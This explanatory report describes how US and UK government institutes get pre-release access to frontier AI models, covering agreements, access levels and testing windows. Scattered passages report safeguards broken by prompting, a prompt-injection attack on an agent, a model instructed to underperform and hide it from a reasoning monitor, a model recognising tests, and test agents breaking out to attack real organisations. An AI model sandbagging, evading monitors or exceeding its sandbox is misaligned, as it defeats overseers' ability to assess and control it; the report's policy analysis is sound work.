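# How governments get access to frontier AI models before release

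## Government testing before release and the bodies involved

In pre-deployment testing, a government body examines a frontier AI model before the developer releases it to the public. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and permission to test one early is called pre-deployment access. Most of this testing has happened in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI is an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency, and UK AISI is part of a British ministry. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers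 take part voluntarily in both countries. Participation was still voluntary in the United States on 17 November 2026, when a member of Congress called for mandatory reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Why test before release

Cyber misuse is the clearest reason to test models before release. If a model can find software flaws, a hospital's IT contractor can use it to find and patch a flaw in the hospital's systems, but a criminal can use it to break in through the same flaw. Patches take time to write, test and install, so defenders benefit from getting the model first. Testing before release can show that a model has this ability early enough to give them a head start, and the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models is largely based on that idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*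 (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, likens the order's treatment of advanced AI to the control of sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses.

The harm from biological or chemical misuse can't be quickly fixed after a model is released. For example, nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen within weeks. Testers therefore try to measure *uplift*, which is how much more someone with bad intentions can do with the model than with, say, a search engine. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It also found cases in which a model could coach a user and troubleshoot in a way that web search cannot, though models were wrong often enough that they might set a novice back. Those models are long obsolete, and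 answering questions is far from making a weapon. But because accuracy rose so much in two years, a government can learn little about the next model by testing an old one.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to the same 2024 account, users in work with the company Faculty AI broke these safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. A government therefore wants to know what a model could do if the refusals failed, so developers frequently give CAISI a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with its refusals or filters weakened or removed.

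The harm from testing a model late depends on how it is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after a bad finding, but a company that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot, because other people already have copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment of it appears on the office's own NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. After such a release, an assessment can be used to warn buyers but not to control who has the model.

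None of this shows that the tester has to be a government. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, argued for a government tester partly because companies were testing their own models to no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. A good private auditor could solve both problems. The paper's stronger argument is that tests on national security questions require very sensitive knowledge. For example, someone has to know whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is correct. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews, similarly argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

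Early testing also has risks and limits. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Some harms appear only in use, and the UK institute planned in its founding paper to study effects such as bias and damage to trust in institutions partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. Tests can also miss a model's abilities. The institute said from the start that it would not designate any system "safe", so a developer's mention of government testing in a launch announcement does not show that the model passed anything.

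### The stages of a release

A developer typically brings a model out in steps, and a government tester can enter at each of them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | How a government tester can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's research staff | The developer can ask the US government to assess a model still under development |
| Internal use | The developer's employees, for coding, research and their own tests | The developer can hand over a near-final model before any customer has it |
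| Restricted release | Organisations that the developer chooses | Testing can start or continue while the public still has no access |
| General release | Anyone, through an app, a paid connection or a download | Any government can test what the public can use, with or without the developer's help |

Not every model goes through all four stages. Some stay inside the company for months or permanently, and a developer that publishes a model's weights may skip the restricted stage.

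"Before release" can refer to either of the last two stages. CAISI's agreements provide for evaluation before a model is publicly available. The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets an earlier deadline. It offers the government a window of up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a covered frontier model to trusted partners. A covered frontier model is one that the director of the National Security Agency determines to have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Trusted partners are organisations outside government that receive the model before general release. If a test begins after trusted partners such as a bank or a power company have the model, but before the public does, it is still "pre-deployment" in the ordinary sense even though it has missed the order's window.

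A check just before general release also comes too late to prevent earlier problems. Employees can misuse a model internally, and a model with network access can cause damage during training or testing. CAISI has turned to this problem too. In November 2026, NIST listed among its news a set of key practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The June order lets a developer involve the government while a model is under development, but the developer chooses when.

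### Test access and use access

Test access lets a government body measure a model's capabilities and risks, while use access lets it use the model for its own work, such as finding flaws in its software. News reports often call both "access", although they differ in most practical respects. A tester may want a version without refusals for a few weeks to produce an assessment, whereas a user generally wants the finished product for the length of the contract, for tasks such as patching servers or translating documents.

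The June order covers access for testing and access for use in separate sections. The 30-day window is in the section on testing. The provisions on use direct the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued three days later, also concerns access for use. It directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

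A government can keep access to a model for testing while giving up access for use. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. At the same time, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had outlined a six-month phase-out of government use of Anthropic's tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI could therefore test models that other agencies were supposed to stop using. A report that an agency "lacks access" to a model may mean only that its staff cannot use it, and a report that the government "has early access" does not show that anyone ran a safety test.

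The arrangements themselves can blur the line between testing a model and using it. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review window to probe models for offensive as well as defensive applications, and an agency that conducts cyber operations has an obvious interest in a model that is good at them. The order allows conditions on how the government may use a model during the window but does not specify them. The detailed framework might specify them. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Testing can also directly support government use. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI during procurement.

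### The bodies and their powers

Both institutes date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). On the second day Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, then a few months old, into the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ten countries and the European Union also met leading developers that day to discuss testing before and after deployment. The session's record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), says participants recognised "the importance" of working together on tests, which is weaker than the agreement to "state-led testing" in the UK government chair's summary of the summit.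 In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the responsible minister, said in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on bias. But the institute had published bias tests a year before, including one in which a model steered a teenager with affluent parents towards diplomacy 93% of the time and one with less affluent parents 13% of the time. On 3 June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that CAISI would replace the US AI Safety Institute, and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

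CAISI is the main point of contact between the AI industry and the US government on testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, chiefly of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Experts from other agencies join its national security tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the current agreements also support testing in classified environments. In autumn 2026 the office, still called CAISI here, took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI has no statute of its own, and as of May 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would give it one. Its budget is $10 million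 a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Associated Press also reported in November that CAISI lacked a permanent leader and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after launch, and reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator, and in 2024 it described its work as a "secondary check" on developers and said it was not responsible for their release decisions.

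Three other American bodies come to the subject from cybersecurity:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Under the June order its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defence agency, which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue binding directives, but these bind civilian federal agencies and not AI developers.
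- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House under a law of 2021. Its director has a consulting role in the order's testing arrangements.

The Energy Department's nuclear security laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have knowledge that no AI company could lawfully collect for itself. Their staff know enough about weapon design to judge whether a model's answers on the subject are dangerous. CAISI lists the Energy Department among the agencies with which it develops and conducts evaluations. The laboratories, which contractors run for the government, advise and test but have no authority over AI developers.

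The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that regulates the developers of frontier models. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, a binding law backed by fines. The Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before a release. In the US, the June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a poor result at CAISI or the NSA does not by itself stop a release.

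The US government can still intervene in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and lists this among approaches separate from the order's voluntary scheme.

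## The voluntary agreements that give testing institutes access

CAISI and UK AISI cannot demand a model from a developer, so they get access by signing agreements with one company at a time. CAISI has announced agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The press releases summarise the agreements but do not include the signed texts, so the public knows the purpose of each agreement but very little about its detailed terms.

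### One agreement from start to finish

OpenAI's agreement with CAISI is a useful example because the company has described some of the testing that followed. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced it on 29 August 2024, together with a matching agreement with Anthropic. NIST did not say who made the first approach, but it did say that the testing would build on general voluntary commitments that leading developers, including OpenAI, had already made to the Biden administration.

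That document is a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two memoranda as not legally binding. If OpenAI released a model without showing it to CAISI first, CAISI could complain but could not use the memorandum to stop the release.

OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. They also agreed to research together how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement does not define a major new model or specify how many days testing would last or what OpenAI must do with the suggestions. An outsider can't tell, for example, whether the agreement covers a modest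 update to an existing model.

The public record also contains no confidentiality terms, although both sides have secrets to protect. The developer hands over an unreleased product, and the government may ask questions whose wording would help someone build a weapon. Classified test sites can protect some of these secrets. In March 2026 CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). US officials did not say in May 2026 which models CAISI had tested, according to *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Developers can disclose tests themselves, as OpenAI did when it confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the public launch.

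No published timetable sets when a test starts or ends. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built. Its team later attacked the released version, so at least part of the testing came after the launch. When the team found a way to break in, it told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

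The public record shows no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta had done up to June 2026, or sign and later withhold a model. The government can then only press the company, as it did with Meta.

### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were made more than a year before September 2025, the date some accounts give. The mistake probably comes from NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, a page published on 25 September 2025. The page reports security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work with the two companies. It announces no new agreement, and it says CAISI had already been helping American developers for a year.

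CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST disclosed this on 5 May 2026, when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said the changes reflected America's AI Action Plan (the Trump administration's AI strategy) and the commerce secretary's directives to CAISI. A spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Officials did not say which terms had changed.

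The three newer agreements cover testing before and after release, along with research. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that Microsoft would work with the government to test its frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. Her description does not specify what Microsoft must hand over, or when.

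Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the three agreements. On 11 May the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's website, according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that CAISI's site did not then give the specifics of the testing arrangement. Testing seems to have continued after the removal. In June the Korean publisher Herald Corp, citing the *New York Times*, reported that all five companies had submitted their latest models to CAISI.

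NIST also gave CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations in the May announcement. It described testing both before and after release, then counted "such evaluations" together without saying how many were on unreleased models. It also published no list of the models, so a reader can't tell whether separate cyber and biology tests of one model count as two evaluations. Nor can a reader work out from the count what share of new frontier models CAISI tested before release.

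### How the TRAINS Taskforce brings in other agencies

To draw on other agencies' expertise, the US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, and CAISI now chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members from outside the Commerce Department:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
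- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST's page does not name those that joined later. The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

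Taskforce members work under CAISI's agreement with the developer. A biologist at the National Institutes of Health could, for example, help judge a model's answers about a virus without the agency negotiating its own agreement. Members also lend equipment, design new tests and take part in joint *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system fail.

Under this arrangement, a developer does not have to negotiate with ten agencies, and the agencies do not each have to build a testing team. But a company that signs with a small standards office may also be showing its model to military and intelligence staff. It is unclear from the announcements whether a developer can accept CAISI's testers and refuse those from a particular agency.

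### UK AISI's agreements

UK AISI's arrangements work in much the same way. OpenAI describes its agreement with the institute as voluntary, like the one with CAISI. Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI at the same time as its American one, and Fox Business describes the two as similar. Anthropic has also worked with both governments. NIST reported in September 2025 that CAISI carried out its research on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in partnership with UK AISI.

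OpenAI gives the fullest account of the work done under such an agreement. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two sides met roughly once a week. When UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and UK AISI tested it again. OpenAI also built special configurations of its systems when earlier results suggested that the testers needed them.

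The American test of ChatGPT Agent was more like an inspection of one product, though CAISI had also been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year. OpenAI argues that ongoing testing produces more than a single pre-launch test. That is plausible, since a safeguard that has been fixed can fail against a new attack a month later. But continuous testing has no obvious point for the tester to give a verdict, so it may be less useful to a government that wants to know whether a particular model is ready for release.

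OpenAI's account does not reproduce the agreement, and it describes what the company chose to share rather than what it was required to share. UK AISI is not a regulator, so a developer can withhold a particular model from it while continuing to cooperate on others.

### Developers with no known agreement

In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relied on *New York Times* reporting. The administration had pressed the company through confidential emails. Meta's policy team was negotiating with the Commerce Department, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026), and the company said it hoped to sign soon, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026). By mid-November 2026, there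 had been no report that Meta had signed.

Meta tests its models without CAISI. In its account of its safety work, it promises reports on its risk assessments, test results and reasons for releasing a model. It also hires outside testers. One of them, Irregular, accidentally gave a Meta model internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the model broke into another company's service, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026). An agreement with CAISI would not necessarily have prevented this, since Irregular said the same problem had affected Anthropic, which has had an agreement since 2024.

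CAISI has not announced an agreement with any Chinese developer. It has still evaluated models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which it could do without permission because their weights were public.

| Developer | Known agreement with CAISI, mid-November 2026 | When CAISI can test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Memoranda of August 2024, since renegotiated | Before and after release |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Agreements of 5 May 2026 | Before and after release |
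| Meta | None known; the two sides were negotiating in June 2026 | After release, or earlier if Meta consents |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | None known | After release |

Whether Meta is the only American holdout depends on which companies count as major developers. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, does not appear in CAISI's announcements either. The White House has told developers that its separate testing scheme, drawn up under the June order, will not cover open-weight models, including Nemotron and Meta's Llama. Some American models may therefore reach the public without a government test under either arrangement.

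### The argument over voluntary access

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. The US institute signed its first two less than ten months after the Biden administration announced plans to create it, and Congress has still not established the office by law. Agreements are also easier to revise than laws. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible because AI changes fast, and the government has already updated the two older ones.

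OpenAI's speed in fixing flaws in ChatGPT Agent is weaker evidence for a voluntary system. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the computer systems the agent could reach and to impersonate the user on other websites. Any company would want to fix such flaws quickly, whether it had invited the tester or a law had required the test.

Supporters can also argue that a company is more candid with a partner than with a regulator. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. A company might share less if any weakness found could be used as evidence in a case against it. OpenAI's description of the testing doesn't settle the point, though, because it includes no comparison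 with a compulsory test.

Governments' expertise is a good reason for them to test models, but it does not show that the testing should be voluntary. CAISI's specialists broke into ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that tricks an AI agent into following someone else's instructions, and they could do the same if a law required the testing. Voluntary cooperation matters more for getting the company's help. A law can require OpenAI to provide a model, but it could not easily make OpenAI's engineers explain the system patiently every week.

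The main objection to these agreements is that the company being tested decides whether to sign, which models to hand over and how early, and whether to act on the findings. The security work described by OpenAI is a weak test of this objection, because the company and the government wanted the same thing. If CAISI instead found that a model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, and advised a three-month delay while a competitor was about to launch, the company would have a strong commercial reason to dispute the finding or ignore it. Neither NIST's announcements nor OpenAI's account describes a case in which testers delayed a release that the developer wanted to make.

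A tester that depends on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to criticise them. CAISI needs Anthropic and OpenAI to give it access to their next models, so it has a reason to keep embarrassing results private. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell, partly because they can't read the agreements and partly because the companies provide much of the public account. When NIST reported its work with the two companies in September 2025, it referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards.

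Developers' growing use of private evaluators also makes the role of government testing less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what that role is if companies are encouraged to hire their own testers too. Access to classified knowledge only partly distinguishes CAISI from private firms, which can do similar work on ordinary product security.

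The government also has power over the companies. Stanciuc describes the federal reviews as voluntary "at least in name", and the pressure on Meta shows why. *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about military use rather than testing, but it may still make other developers that depend on federal goodwill wary of refusing tests.

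Informal pressure can get a company to negotiate, but it is a poor substitute for a stable right of access because it depends on who is in office. CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns was reportedly pushed out as director after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In August OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's AI specialists the central role in any cybersecurity testing. OpenAI may have made the request because it respects CAISI's skill, because it prefers testers it already knows, or both.

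A government can require some parts of a test by law and leave others voluntary. For example, it could require developers to hand over each major model a fixed number of days before release, but leave the weekly meetings and special configurations to voluntary agreement. American companies could then no longer stay out, but the law would have much less effect on a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from abroad.

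## What testers receive and how long they have

An agreement with a developer can give a government anything from a login to a full copy of the model. Most testers get something close to a login. They send the model questions or tasks and study its responses, which is called *black-box* access. With *grey-box* access they can also retrain the model on their own examples or see some of its internal calculations, and with *white-box* access they can see and change everything inside it. These definitions follow *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Other writers define the categories differently. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for retraining and for versions of the model that don't refuse requests. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "black-box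 access" alone whether the developer had removed the refusals.

### The levels of access

The lowest level of access is to the finished product, with its refusals and filters working. Testers can find out what an ordinary user could get from the model and whether known tricks still get past the refusals. This adds little security risk for the developer, because customers will soon have the same thing. But when the model refuses, testers can't see what it would have answered. This happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, below the expert benchmark of 80%. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so nobody can tell from those two scores alone whether Astra matches the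 experts.

Testers can settle that question with a reduced-safeguard version, which answers requests the finished product would refuse. To make one, the developer may have to remove both the model's training to refuse and the *classifiers*, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers also need the normal version to measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. When CAISI tested GPT-5.5 for cyber risks, its specialists worked with the launch version and turned to a copy with fewer refusals when the launch version refused. Sharing a reduced-safeguard version is a greater security risk because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a dishonest tester could use it to carry out a cyberattack.

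Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If testers can read this *chain of thought*, they can better tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it failed on purpose. But the model may leave things out. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide its reasoning but not that it normally does. The developer's main risk in sharing the full reasoning is probably that a competitor could train its own model to imitate it.

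*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A tester can use it to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous skill or only hid it. This matters most for models that users can retrain, either because the weights are public or because the developer offers retraining as a service. A failed attempt proves little, because someone with better examples might succeed. A successful one can also be hard to interpret, since the examples may have taught the model the skill. The tester also ends up with examples that can undo the safeguards, which could help an attacker if they leaked.

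*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Testers can search them for information that the model leaves out of its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company did this with a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In some of the conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the task as a test with a grader to satisfy. The translation could be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't show how the model would act outside a test. Access to internals also exposes trade secrets. Even *log-probabilities*, a model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is, can reveal the model's size and parts of its design. With fuller access, someone might be able to reconstruct some of the weights.

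With a copy of the weights, testers could do all of this without the developer's help and repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. They could also find out what a thief could do with the model. They would learn much less about the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, which run separately from the model. This level of access is the most dangerous for the developer, because it can't take back a leaked copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a compromise in which testers examine the internals through a connection to the developer's servers, or at its offices, so the weights stay with the developer.

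### What CAISI and UK AISI have had

System cards from two developers give the clearest evidence of what the institutes have received. The table draws on OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and Anthropic's for Opus 5, released in July 2026.

| Level | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model close to release | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 |
| Reduced-safeguard version | GPT-5.5 with fewer cyber refusals | GPT-5.5 with fewer cyber refusals; Opus 5 without external classifiers |
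| Full reasoning | None known | Opus 5 |
| Fine-tuning | None known | None known |
| Activations | None known | None known |
| Weights | None known, apart from public weights | None known, apart from public weights |

"None known" is weaker than "none", because the agreements are not public and a developer may not list everything it shared. But it is consistent with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the most access OpenAI gave any outside tester of GPT-5 was to a version with its filters off or without its training against harmful answers. CAISI and UK AISI both tested the model, but the index gives only the highest level of access that any tester received.

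UK AISI reportedly could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Testers also need information that they can't get by querying a model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: what the developer trained the model on, how it will deploy the model, what it found in its own tests and which safeguards it uses. For example, a low score on virology questions probably reflects a real lack of knowledge if the developer removed virology papers from the training data. Otherwise, the testers have more reason to suspect that the model is deliberately underperforming or that they prompted it badly.

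Developers can give this information in a form that testers cannot check. OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement was of some use, but METR could not verify it. Full test transcripts would have let METR do so, but they can contain details about particular pathogens or weak safeguards, so a company has a legitimate reason to restrict who reads them.

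### Checkpoints, computing power and classified sites

Testers usually receive a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training, and the developer may keep training the model afterwards. OpenAI described the GPT-5.5 checkpoint it gave both institutes as representative of the launch version. Anthropic gave UK AISI earlier checkpoints of Opus 5. UK AISI compared one of these with the released versions of older Claude models in its tests for sabotage of safety research, so some of the differences it found may have changed by launch. A longer testing period can make this problem worse. If testers get four weeks before launch, their copy will be at least four weeks old by launch, unless the developer had already stopped changing the model. The developer could let testers repeat the most important tests on the final version.

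The connection to the model can also be faulty. When UK AISI tested Astra, summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing, including up to 80% of them in long simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI had planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber tests.

Developers also limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. At the normal limits, testers may not be able to run a test often enough for reliable statistics. They may also lack computing power. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million *tokens* (short pieces of text) for each attempt at a narrow cyber task and 100 million for each attempt at breaking into a simulated network. The model's performance was still improving at those limits, so a criminal with a larger budget might do better than the testers. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that can reduce waste by ending the repeats of a test once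 the estimate is precise or stable enough.

A hacking test also needs a secure place to run. The institute has disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A realistic test gives an agent tools and a network to attack, and a mistake in the network's setup can let the agent reach systems outside the test.

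CAISI's agreements allow testing at classified sites, where only people with a security clearance can take part. A clearance takes far longer than a week to arrange, so CAISI has to rely on people who already hold one when the model arrives. NIST's announcement doesn't explain how a company's model reaches such a site. If the company installs a copy there, the government has custody of the weights, even if its testers are only allowed to send the model questions.

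Ordinary precautions can reduce the risk of leaks at any site. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and access only to what each tester needs. They also warn that people who test models from several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another, a risk these controls don't remove. CAISI has agreements with five competing developers.

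### Protecting both the model and the test questions

In an ordinary test, at least one side has to trust the other with a secret. If testers send their questions to the developer's servers, the developer could read them and train its next model on them, and high scores on that test would then mean little. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it risks losing its product. Government testers' questions may also be sensitive in themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the testers' secrets especially badly.

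CAISI's work with OpenMined is meant to address this problem. Their March 2026 agreement covers tests in which the model, the data or the questions stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They plan to use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying the sensitive data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. This is a research agreement, and NIST does not report that CAISI has tested a frontier model this way. NIST mentions measuring gains in workforce productivity as one possible use.

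*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google tried the approach on a Gemini Flash Lite model in August 2026. The test ran inside a *secure enclave*, a sealed computing environment designed so that even the machine's operator can't read what is being processed. Cryptographic checks let each side confirm that its secrets stay protected. The setup hid the model's weights from the evaluators and their questions from Google. The questions came from unpublished sets held by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

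Isaac and colleagues suggest that the method could be useful to government bodies and for cybersecurity tests. But it is easier to apply to a set of written questions than to many government tests. In a cyber test the model may work for hours on a simulated network, and specialists may want to read its reasoning and change their approach as they go. Before the pilot, Charnock and colleagues wrote that such tools would probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become less burdensome before anyone could rely on them at scale. They noted, for example, that secure enclaves required all parties to be online at the same time.

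### Testing windows in days

Few developers publish how long government testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the periods disclosed in system cards and testers' reports. The figures below are second-hand, and miclchen used an AI model to research them and spot-checked the results. The table includes two private testers for comparison: METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

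| Model and launch | Tester | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | About 21 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | 7 days, including at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
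| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | 7 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. The longest government testing window in the table is less than a third of that. The US order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days for the models it covers. The table probably isn't a fair sample, because it leaves out tests of undisclosed length. UK AISI's longer work on OpenAI's biological safeguards isn't comparable, because it didn't have to finish before a particular launch.

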